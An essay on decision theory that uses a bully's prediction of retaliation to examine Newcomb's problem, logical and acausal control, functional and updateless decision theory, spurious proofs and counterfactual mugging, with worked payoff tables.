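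Even when people can predict one another better than chance, their predictions may not be accurate enough to benefit those who have the trait being predicted. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that players could predict one another better than chance, yet selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to do so. The study tested Frank's version of an idea from biology, that altruism could survive if altruists carried a reliable visible mark, such as a green beard. Frank (2005), in a reply with the same title and the subtitle "Still Kicking?", restated his view that economists may credit people with tastes beyond self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hamper people in competing for resources. A taste for revenge meets this standard only if the attacks it prevents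 would have harmed the person more than the fights it leads to.

### From cooperation to retaliation

All these experiments are indirect evidence about bullies, because predicting whether someone will cooperate differs from predicting whether she will hit back. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma chooses calmly soon after the conversation, often with a plan already in mind, whereas a victim responds while hurt, frightened or angry. She may not know beforehand what she will do, so there may be no settled intention for the bully to detect. But readiness to fight may show in ways that readiness to cooperate does not. Sparks and colleagues cite research in which features of a person's voice predicted aggression.

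Bullies also differ from the people who made the predictions. Most participants were students who had just met and had little money at stake. A school bully may have known his victim for months and has more to lose by misjudging her. It is unclear how much acquaintance helps, because the groups of acquaintances studied were too small. In Brosig's data, the few predictions between people who already knew each other were all correct, but in the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, slightly below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance.

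*Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies a closer case, a game in which people have to predict costly punishment. In this hold-up problem, one person commits something to a joint venture and the other can then take advantage of the commitment. The injured party can give up money to punish. One player sends the other a message before the game, and the experimenters measure the players' beliefs. Dufwenberg and colleagues conjecture that messages raise people's expectations, so that disappointment makes them angrier and others foresee a greater risk of punishment. As in the bully's problem, one player has to consider how another will react to mistreatment, although here the punishment is financial and the players can send a message first.

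Even a perfect experiment on predicting retaliation would not show how much safer a person becomes by being ready to fight if it only compared different people. Suppose that bullies avoid tall people, and that tall people are readier to fight. Fighters as a group would then suffer fewer attacks, but a short person who became ready to fight would be no safer, because she would still be short. Someone deciding what kind of person to be should therefore use for *r* and *s* the attack rates that she herself would face with and without the readiness. The gap between these may be smaller than the gap between fighters and everyone else.

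### Reputation, visible disposition and prediction

Readiness to retaliate can benefit a person through her reputation, by showing in her manner, or by affecting a prediction of the decision she is now making. Slepnev's argument does not distinguish between these three routes, but they reward different things.

The act of hitting back can itself be worthwhile because of its effect on reputation. In the bully game, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.6 later attacks on average. Later bullies only have to remember what happened to the last one, so the experiments on strangers, which concern reading character, do not count against this benefit. Wei Dai's warning about downsides still applies, because a head teacher or the police may also hear what happened.

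A visible readiness to retaliate helps the victim before anyone attacks. Her face, voice or bearing gives the bully some reason to expect a fight, and he goes elsewhere. The condition *H*(*s* − *r*) > *Cr* measures this benefit, and would also cover the pheromones in Slepnev's joke. Once a bully has attacked, her manner has failed to deter him, and hitting back cannot change how she looked beforehand. She would do better if she could keep the fierce manner without the readiness to retaliate, since she would then avoid having to fight. But the more people manage this, the less reason a bully has to trust appearances.

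Both of these benefits need only causal control, but the remaining one needs logical control. Suppose a bully attacks a victim who has always seemed meek, in a place where nobody else can see them. She has no reputation to protect, but she could still have a reason to hit back if the bully predicted her response by working through the same reasoning she is going through now. Her decision would then settle his prediction by logical control, as the choice of soup settled what the friend had written.

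Wei Dai's objection is strongest here, because a bully who judges his target by posture and gossip would have made the same prediction whatever she now decides. Successful prediction in the experiments does not show that people have this kind of control over one another's predictions either. Reed and colleagues found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than people who showed contempt. An observer who noticed the smiles could predict better than chance, but a player who smiled and then changed her mind would not change what he had predicted.

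## How can a decision control something it does not cause?

Philosophers have mostly debated control over other people's predictions using a simpler case than bullying, in which someone predicts which of two boxes you will take.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, one of Slepnev's two examples, you can take only a closed box, or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She predicts 99 per cent of people correctly, whichever choice they make, and you know all this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969.

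*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It weighs each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. If you take only the closed box, there is a 99 per cent chance that it contains the million, so your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the chance of the million is one per cent and you get the $1,000 in any case, so your expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

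Causal decision theory evaluates both options using the same probabilities for anything your act cannot affect. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so the probability *p* that it holds the million is the same for both options. Taking only the closed box brings $1,000,000*p* on average, and taking both brings $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise you to take both, whether or not she saw any money.

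People who take one box usually leave much richer, but causal decision theorists don't think this shows that they chose well. Someone who takes one box has usually had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone who takes both has usually had a choice between nothing and $1,000. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. Most of the others did not know the problem well enough or were undecided.

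Evidential decision theory seems to go wrong when a correlation has nothing to do with the decision. Kocurek describes a standard case in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, where smoking is harmless but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, so under the theory you should not smoke. But giving up cigarettes would not remove the lesion, so you would lose the pleasure of smoking for nothing. Anyone who thinks you should take one box because your decision controls the prediction has to explain why your decision about smoking doesn't also control the lesion.

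### Two identical programs

The influence is easiest to see when two decisions match perfectly. Suppose that two copies of a deterministic program run on computers so far apart that no signal can pass between them before they decide. Each copy receives exactly the same inputs and is programmed to seek money only for itself. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

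Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand, because a copy that does so ends up a thousand dollars richer whatever the other one does. But the same code with the same inputs gives the same output, so either both copies receive a million or both receive a thousand. One copy cannot take the thousand while the other sends it a million. Small differences between the copies need not matter. If one room were blue and the other red, they would still choose alike as long as wall colour played no part in their reasoning about money.

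One objection is that only one of the matching outcomes is actually possible. If the code leads to taking the thousand, both copies sending a million is just as impossible as the copies choosing differently. Someone who had already run the program would know this, but the program has not yet worked it out while it is deliberating. It can rule out a mismatch from its own code and the set-up, but it cannot yet rule out either matching outcome. Its deliberation determines which of them occurs.

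### Controlling a constant program

Nesov made this idea precise in *Controlling Constant Programs*. He modelled the whole world as a program that has no inputs and whose output is a payoff. Let *A* be the number that the agent's own program outputs, 1 for the closed box alone and 2 for both boxes. Let [*A* = 1] stand for 1 if the agent takes only the closed box and for 0 if it does not, and similarly for [*A* = 2]. With a perfect predictor, the world's output *W* in Newcomb's problem is

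*W* = 1,000,000 × [*A* = 1] + 1,000 × [*A* = 2].

Nothing here can vary, because *A* is the output of a fixed program. If you replaced *A* with that program's code, you would have one long calculation with one answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei stands outside his world and can act on it to see what happens, but Emmy is part of hers. In Emmy's case, the paper asks, "how do we formalize the idea of 'choosing' at all?"

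Nesov's answer is based on what the agent knows. The agent may have the world's complete code, but it normally cannot work out the world's output in advance, because the output depends on a decision it has not yet made. The statement "*A* = 1" is unusual because the agent normally cannot deduce whether it is true, but can make it true or false by deciding. The decision also settles whatever follows from the statement.

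The agent uses this by looking for proofs that if it gives a certain output, the world will give a certain payoff. Slepnev had described this basic procedure in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. From the formula above, the agent can prove that if *A* = 1 then *W* = 1,000,000, and that if *A* = 2 then *W* = 1,000. When its search ends, it chooses the option with the highest payoff it has proved, so it outputs 1. This makes "*A* = 1" true, so by the first proof *W* = 1,000,000. Nesov calls a pair of proofs like this a "moral argument", because it justifies the agent's action.

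The formula above shows two places where the agent's decision matters. In a more realistic version, the predictor runs a program of her own. Let *P* be its output. Her code may look nothing like the agent's, but it always gives the same answer. The world's output is now

*W* = 1,000,000 × [*P* = 1] + 1,000 × [*A* = 2].

If the agent considers only the places where it visibly acts, it finds just the last term. It then holds *P* fixed while trying both values of *A* and concludes, as a causal decision theorist would, that taking both boxes brings 1,000 more. A commenter called Drahflow suggested replacing the agent's program in the world's code with each possible action in turn, running the code each time, and choosing the action with the best outcome. This works for the first formula but fails for the second, which the agent can get right only by first proving that *P* = *A*.

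For this reason Nesov warned against stating a decision problem as a function whose input is the agent's action. The input shows only one of the two routes by which the decision affects the payoff. He recommended putting the agent's program back into the world's code and leaving the agent to work out from scratch what depends on its decision.

Adding a random fault that reverses the prediction one time in a hundred extends the model to a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The agent can then prove that the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives. The two approaches differ about the lesion. The output of the agent's program doesn't logically imply anything about who was born with it, so an agent that relies on proofs has no reason not to smoke.

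Nesov took the wider idea from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision could control its surroundings through more points than the agent's actual location. In Wei Dai's updateless theory, the agent then had to infer where those points were, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Ambient decision theory replaces that module with first-order logic, the standard formal system for proofs, as Nesov and his co-authors explain in their wiki entry. This makes the theory precise but demands a great deal of the agent. Will Sawin, another commenter on Nesov's post, thought the most pressing question was what to do in worlds too complicated for such proofs. Human life is one of them, since no victim could prove anything about what a bully will predict.

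### Proofs about options not taken

The procedure needs proofs about every option, and it could go badly wrong on those the agent will reject. In standard logic, "if *A* = 2 then *W* = 1,000" is true whenever *A* is not 2, and logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. When the agent takes only the closed box, it is equally true that if *A* = 2 then *W* is fifty billion. The agent therefore cannot work out what it is giving up from the truth of such statements.

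Slepnev argued that the agent will not be tempted by impossibly large payoffs. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes would bring fifty billion dollars. It would then take both boxes and receive $1,000, so it would have proved something false. This cannot happen if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

That argument excludes proofs that make an option look too good, but not proofs that make one look too bad. Suppose an agent acts on the first complete set of proofs it finds, and these show that it would get nothing by taking only the closed box and $1,000 by taking both. The agent takes both, as the predictor foresaw, and gets $1,000. The claim about taking only the closed box is vacuously true because the agent didn't do that, so the agent has proved nothing false, but it has missed out on $999,000. Löb's theorem makes this a real danger, since it states that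 if a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. A March 2012 follow-up to *What a reduction of "could" could look like* is titled *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

The proposed safeguard is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some option. If it can, it takes that option at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how this works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the proof system proved that taking only the closed box would bring $42. It can also prove, directly from the world's code, that doing so would bring $1,000,000. Both can be true only if the agent does not take the closed box alone, so the system can prove that the agent won't. The rule then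 makes the agent take the closed box alone, so the system has proved something false. A sound system therefore cannot prove the claim about $42.

Nesov gave the same rule in 2012 to a reader who asked why the agent could not prove that it would not take an option. Such a proof would ruin the procedure, because anything would then follow from taking that option. The rule ensures that the agent can never find such a proof unless its reasoning is unsound. The options it rejects therefore look to it like consistent possible worlds, though they are not.

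The rule has two weaknesses. First, the agent in the model needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs. Second, the argument assumes that the agent can prove the real payoff of each option, which would contradict the spurious proof. If it cannot, it may prove only the spurious payoff and never find a contradiction.

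### Dependence and control

If one thing is a function of another, it is not obvious that the second controls the first. Whether you have an odd or even number of eyes open depends entirely on you, but it would be strange to list this among the things you control. A defender of logical control can reply that this seems strange only because nothing important depends on the number. If a lamp lit whenever the number was odd, it would be natural to say that you control the lamp by winking. The purpose of a notion of control in decision theory is to identify what would result from each of the agent's options. In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars depends on *P*, and *P* depends on what the agent decides.

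This reply justifies taking the dependence into account, but the word "control" still suggests a one-sided relation. With the identical programs, each output follows from the other, so it is more accurate to say that the programs' shared calculation determines both. Similarly, two calculators will both show that 7 does not divide 1,331, but pressing the keys on one does not operate the other. A deliberating copy is carrying out the shared calculation, so it should still choose as though it were choosing for both. But it cannot make the other copy do anything that the other copy's own reasoning would not lead it to do.

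Logical control also requires more than a reliable correlation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor tests people for a gene that has a 99.9 per cent correlation with taking both boxes. The gene is a better guide than the original predictor, but your decision doesn't determine which genes you have, so the post recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor simulates your reasoning instead, the post recommends taking one. Like the gene, the smiles and postures discussed in the previous section can correlate with a decision without being logically controlled by it.

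### Functional decision theory and its critics

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented logical control to philosophers as a general theory of rational choice, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) developed it further. In this theory, an agent considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. The same function may be computed in several places, such as the agent's head and a predictor's model of the agent. The papers call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence*.

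The title of their paper refers to another test case. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He will look for you using a book, written in advance, that lists where you will be. You can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and arrive exhausted. Causal decision theory gives no stable advice, because the more confident you become that you will stay, the better fleeing looks. Kocurek compares how the three theories deal with the standard cases. All three theories multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add the results, but they use different probabilities.

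| Theory | Probability it uses | Newcomb's problem | Lesion | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | That of the outcome, given that you do the act | Take one box | Don't smoke | Stay |
| Causal | That the outcome would occur if you did the act | Take both | Smoke | No stable advice |
| Functional | That the outcome would occur if your decision algorithm selected the act | Take one box | Smoke | Stay |

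In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gives insane advice. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you, you can stop him by paying one dollar, and you will never face a similar situation again. The theory tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

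In another of his examples, a man who follows functional decision theory is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So the theory advises him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

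Both examples rely on more than logical control. The target of the blackmail knows about the threat, and the man knows that he exists. The theory's advice is strange because under it they must choose as though they did not know these things. Someone could accept that a decision settles what a predictor foresaw and still take account of everything they have observed. In the original Newcomb's problem, the chooser has not seen inside the closed box, so there is no such knowledge to ignore.

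Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Once the blackmail letter has arrived, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may receive fewer letters, but an environment that punished followers of the theory would reverse the result. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cared about other people or was vengeful. This is close to Frank's account of anger, and in the case of the bully it works just as well as logical control. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

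*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses the question of who does better as an argument against causal decision theory, citing a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in every box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right three times out of four. Since she never predicted that you would buy both, at least one box contains money. A causal decision theorist must then think that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50, and so buys it. But buyers find the money only a quarter of the time, so on average they get back 75 cents for each dollar they spend.

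*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a formal way to compare decision theories by what would happen if an intervention, such as education or public policy, made a whole population follow each one. Under certain assumptions, a new theory called personal decision theory performs best by this measure. It says that people should choose the option that would bring them the most by their own subjective estimate. The measure suits someone who is choosing a rule for many people, but it doesn't settle what a person who already has the blackmailer's letter should do, since Schwarz can agree that a rule is good for a population and still deny that this person should follow it now.

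### What if a fixed algorithm gave another output?

Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if its algorithm selected an option it does not select. But a fixed algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would happen if 7 and 5 made 13. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from something impossible *counterpossibles*. When the impossibility is logical or mathematical, contributors to LessWrong usually call them *logical counterfactuals*. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the theory needs an account of them, and neither they nor Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have a satisfactory one.

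Schwarz explains why this is a serious gap. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a false mathematical statement. By that standard, if the algorithm recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty but would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent that supposes the falsehood must also presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. It is also unclear how much else would change, such as whether the algorithm would give different answers to other problems.

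The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, doubting that there could be a definite answer to how the rest of mathematics would differ if one part of it did. Defenders of functional decision theory often reply that causal decision theory also needs impossible suppositions. The blogger thinks that, even if it does, those suppositions are less troubling than ones about what other algorithms would output.

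Causal decision theory has a related problem. Under deterministic laws, the past fixes what you will do, so if you had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* responds to Arif Ahmed's argument that causal decision theorists cannot rationally bet that such laws are true. It offers two repairs, one of which uses impossible worlds. Functional decision theory is therefore not alone in needing impossible worlds, though it relies on them in every problem where the agent is certain of its own algorithm.

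Most people are not certain which algorithm they follow, and Kocurek argues that this removes much of the difficulty for human beings. Someone who doesn't know her algorithm can ask what would happen if it, whichever it is, selected taking one box. This is an ordinary possibility, since she could have been a person who reasoned differently. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion. This seems right about people, but it gives up part of Nesov's idea, because the agent no longer settles a mathematical fact by deciding. She is comparing different agents she might have been, and there are many ways of being someone who takes one box.

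Artificial agents that can read their own code may still need counterpossibles. Kocurek, though a causal decision theorist, thinks they can have them. He suggests that supposing something impossible means considering a reinterpretation of one's words. On this view, Schwarz's worry about probability rests on confusing the agent's use of "not" and "and" with the theorist's. If we keep the two uses apart, the agent can suppose a contradiction in its own language while its probabilities remain coherent in the theorist's. This leaves open which reinterpretations the agent ought to consider. Kocurek mentions that artificial agents might learn from experience which methods of judging counterpossibles give the best results.

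An obstacle to this kind of learning is that agents never see the results of options they do not take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that can take either five dollars or ten. The agent forms its expectations with a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. If the agent begins by expecting little from the ten, it may keep taking the five and never get the evidence that would correct this expectation.

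*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent should erase whatever fixes its decision from its description of the world, instead of supposing something false. Both options are consistent with what remains, so the agent can compare them without contradiction. But it needs to know how much to erase. In Newcomb's problem, it has to erase enough to let the prediction vary with its choice, but not so much that the prediction could be anything. Critics say that choosing what to erase is as hard as the original problem.

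*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, avoids the contradiction in another way. When its agent considers an act that its own policy would never produce, it infers that it must be in a different universe with different rules, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. It then uses its prior over the universes it considers possible to predict what would happen. Two such agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with neither having reason to change its policy. If an agent thinks that defecting would mean it is in a universe where the other player also defects, it does better to cooperate. The agent's conclusion is only as good as its prior over universes.

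*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an agent that doesn't use logical counterfactuals. The agent starts with the action that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere whose outputs match its own decisions, using ordinary evidence such as shared code, a tested simulation or a predictor's record in randomised trials. For each likely match, it calculates what it would gain by choosing for both processes at once and multiplies this by the probability that the match is real. For the remaining probability, it assumes that the rest of the world behaves as causal decision theory expects. It departs from the causal recommendation only if the total is higher.

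This method also handles an objection by the philosopher William MacAskill, who doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one does not, and vice versa. The pragmatic agent can leave the question open because it only needs to translate reliably between the two displays, which it can do. But the method does not explain why a match should count. The agent uses a well-tested match much as an engineer uses a formula that has held up in trials.

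The method gives a definite answer in the bully game. Suppose the victim is deciding, before any attack, whether to be someone who hits back. She thinks there is a probability *t* that the bully's prediction will match her decision, and that otherwise he will attack whatever she decides. If she would submit, he attacks in either case and she loses 10. If she would hit back, he attacks only when his prediction doesn't match her decision, so her expected loss is 16(1 − *t*). She should therefore decide to hit back if *t* is above 0.375. To justify a *t* that high, she needs evidence that his prediction would have been different if she had decided differently.

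## How does controlling a world differ from assigning it a probability?

A victim who wonders whether a bully can predict her can only use evidence to estimate how well he reads people, but what he will foresee if he reads her correctly depends on what she decides. Nesov accused Slepnev of confusing these two kinds of thing. Updateless decision theory (UDT) puts them in separate parts of a formula.

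### The updateless rule

Let *w* be a possible world, in the sense of a set of rules that generates a history. Let *P*(*w*) be the weight that the agent's prior gives to it, and let *U*(*w*, *π*) be the value of what *w* turns into if the agent follows the policy *π*. UDT tells the agent to choose the policy that maximises

Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, *π*),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. The policy appears only in the second factor, so it can no more change the weights than the commuter's decision to drive could change the chance of a rail strike.

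Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described worlds as programs, each of which may run the agent's own program inside it. His version was more general than the formula above because it let an agent have preferences about how all the programs run, taken together. The weighted sum is the special case where the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others. Whether the weights express beliefs or degrees of concern is a separate question.

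In the usual procedure, an agent updates on an observation by discarding the worlds it rules out and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, then picks the best act. UDT skips the discarding and rescaling, but in most situations it leads to the same choice. In Wei Dai's example, an agent predicts draws from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose it is choosing what to say after a single red ball. The worlds where the first ball is white add the same amount to the total whatever it chooses. In the other worlds, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the best answer is 4/9, which is also what an agent that updated would say.

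This also answers an objection from the comments on Slepnev's post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), that UDT carries ignorance forward, whereas a gambler in a casino wants to know which cards he has actually drawn. Another commenter replied that a UDT agent does use evidence, but to identify what its decision affects. A blackjack player's choice after drawing a nine and a seven affects only the worlds where he holds a nine and a seven. UDT and ordinary updating can disagree only if a decision made after one observation also affects worlds where the agent would have observed something else.

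In Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chose the best single response to whatever it had just observed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why he changed this with the following example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers one response at a time may take the $10, because it expects that it would have taken $10 after the other result. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, and the best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

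### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a case in which updating changes the answer. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails.

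| Policy | Heads (weight 0.5) | Tails (weight 0.5) | Average by the prior | Result once you have seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who wants money would want to be someone who pays. After tails, paying costs you $100 and never earns you anything. The $4,950 is an average over both worlds, and all of the gain comes from the heads world, which you are not in. Your decision acausally controls what happens in the heads world, in Nesov's narrow sense, because Omega's prediction there is a prediction of this decision, but it doesn't make heads any more likely.

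Nesov ruled out the easier reasons for paying. The deal is unique and you will never see Omega again, so paying cannot earn you a reputation or a better result next time. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand that would cost you $1,000 if you refused. The coin is also deterministic. If physics contains many branches, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so you cannot take comfort in the idea that a copy of you somewhere is collecting the $10,000.

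Slepnev described the case as two universes with weights that have been "unchanging" since the beginning of time. One reader was puzzled, because someone who has seen tails knows which universe he is in. Slepnev answered that two places depend on the decision, and the second is whatever calculation Omega uses in the heads world to find out what you would do after tails. It is not the version of you who sees heads, because that person has different information and makes no decision about the $100.

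The calculation does not have to be perfect. In Wei Dai's version of the problem, the agent asks how much likelier Omega is to predict payment if the agent pays. With $10,000 at stake against $100, a difference of more than one percentage point is enough to justify paying. Even that small difference has to come from the decision itself, a requirement that the large reward makes easy to overlook.

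LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay once they learn that the coin came up tails, but that they differ about earlier commitments. Suppose that Omega predicts people by scanning them. A causal decision theorist who can commit before the scan will agree to pay, because her commitment affects what the scan finds. If she can commit only after the scan, she will refuse, even if she doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist in that position will still agree if she thinks her decision is correlated with Omega's simulation.

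You can reach the same conclusion as UDT while still updating if Omega predicts you by running an exact simulation, because you might be the simulation. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) treats the prediction as another place where the player acts, with exactly the same information as the real player has after tails. If you think you are equally likely to be in either place, and you care about the money in both, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as before. AlephNeil supports this argument with strong claims, such as that no self persists through time and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. The argument also fails if Omega can predict you without creating anyone who might be you. UDT needs neither these claims nor a simulated person, because under UDT it makes no difference whether the calculation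 that matches your decision has experiences.

Critics of paying Omega can point to other imaginary beings, such as No-mega, invented by a commenter called Caspian, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*, so being a payer is better only when *p* is below about 33 per cent. One reply was that nobody has reason to consider No-mega once Omega has appeared, but this relies on an observation, and under UDT observations don't change the weights. UDT's defenders have to say that the prior already made Omega acting alone more likely than Omega with a No-mega in the background. That seems reasonable, but the advice to pay then depends on a prior over such beings, which is much harder to justify than the even odds of a coin.

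Another commenter offered a more everyday version of Omega's deal. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would feel they owed him the money. But that feeling may come from either of two facts that don't hold in Omega's deal. You have to go on living next door to the neighbour, and it is unclear whether he would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him.

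A symmetrical variant weakens the complaint that payers simply lose. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. People who pay end up $9,900 ahead either way, and people who refuse get nothing. Under causal decision theory, you should still refuse after each result, because paying the $100 in this world never brings the $10,000 in this world. In the original version, someone who sees tails knows that her policy has left her worse off. I find no contradiction in paying in the variant and refusing in the original, but UDT treats the two cases alike.

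### Histories and programs

So far, "world" has meant a set of rules. If it instead means a whole history, the distinction between controlling a world and assigning it a probability looks quite different. Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has four possible histories, each of which is fixed.

| History | Payoff | Probability if you take one box | Probability if you take both |
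|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box full, you take only that | $1,000,000 | 99% | 0 |
| Closed box empty, you take only that | $0 | 1% | 0 |
| Closed box full, you take both | $1,001,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Closed box empty, you take both | $1,000 | 0 | 99% |

Here your decision changes nothing except probabilities. Taking one box makes the first history very likely and rules out the last two.

The same problem can also be described with two programs. In the first, which has weight 0.99, the predictor predicts your choice correctly. In the second, which has weight 0.01, she predicts it incorrectly. If you take one box, the first program yields $1,000,000 and the second yields nothing. If you take both, the first yields $1,000 and the second yields $1,001,000. Your decision changes what each program yields, but the weights stay the same. Each option has the same average payoff under both descriptions,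 so no bet or choice could show which description is right.

Writers on UDT have used both. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, in an older wording, defines the best policy by means of a probability distribution over world-histories. AlephNeil draws decision problems as branching trees, in which fixing the player's strategy gives each branch its probability. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, combines the two in one set of formulas. He starts with a fixed list of programs. A function *M*(*f*, *E*) then gives the probability that the programs would run through the histories *E* if the agent followed the policy *f*, and the agent chooses the *f* with the highest value of

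Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over all the combinations of histories. The list of programs doesn't depend on the policy, but the probabilities of the histories do. In this version, the weight that the agent gives to each program is part of the utility function *U*.

Describing control in terms of histories can make it sound stranger than it is. Parfit's hitchhiker is stranded in a desert, and a driver will take him to town only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. AlephNeil assigns a value of 0 to being left behind, 10 to being rescued without paying, and 9 to being rescued and paying. But if the driver never errs, no history contains both the rescue and the refusal to pay. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a reader called ata described the hitchhiker as paying so that the worlds where he gets the lift will weigh 100 per cent instead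 of 0. This is correct if the worlds are histories, but it would be wrong if they were programs, because paying doesn't change how likely it was that such a driver would come along.

Nesov's distinction therefore still holds in a modified form. When an agent compares policies, it should treat as fixed only the facts that don't depend on its decision. The coin in the mugging is one of these, because the worlds with heads have a total weight of one half whether you pay or refuse, however you count worlds. Nesov's language suits programs because it reserves the word "probability" for facts that don't depend on the decision. Someone who counts histories has to say instead that a decision can change the probabilities of some worlds but not of others.

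His line between ambient and acausal control is less secure, because it also depends on how much one program contains. A program that tosses the coin and computes what follows from both results, as a many-branched physics would, includes both the payment and the reward. The person who pays then controls her own world from within it, so the control is ambient. If the coin is deterministic, as Nesov stipulated, heads and tails require different rules or a different starting point. A program with heads is then a different world from the payer's, and the control is acausal, although she does the same thing for the same reason in both cases.

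### The bully who attacks anyway

Suppose a bully reads people correctly 80 per cent of the time and attacks only those he expects to submit. A victim loses 10 if she submits to an attack and a total of 16 if she fights back.

| Victim's policy | He reads her correctly (weight 0.8) | He misreads her (weight 0.2) | Average before any attack | Result after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit back | He leaves her alone: 0 | He attacks and she fights: −16 | −3.2 | −16 |
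| Submit | He attacks and she submits: −10 | He leaves her alone: 0 | −8 | −10 |

Hitting back is the better policy by 4.8 before an attack, but submitting is better by 6 after one. Once attacked, an agent who still chooses by the prior hits back, while one who updates on the attack submits.

LessWrong's entry on UDT uses a similar example, in which Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals a little anyway. Subgame perfection would require her to let it go, but UDT drops that requirement. According to the entry, it is rational for Alice to be someone who follows through if Bob is unlikely to steal from such people, since she will then rarely have to carry out the threat.

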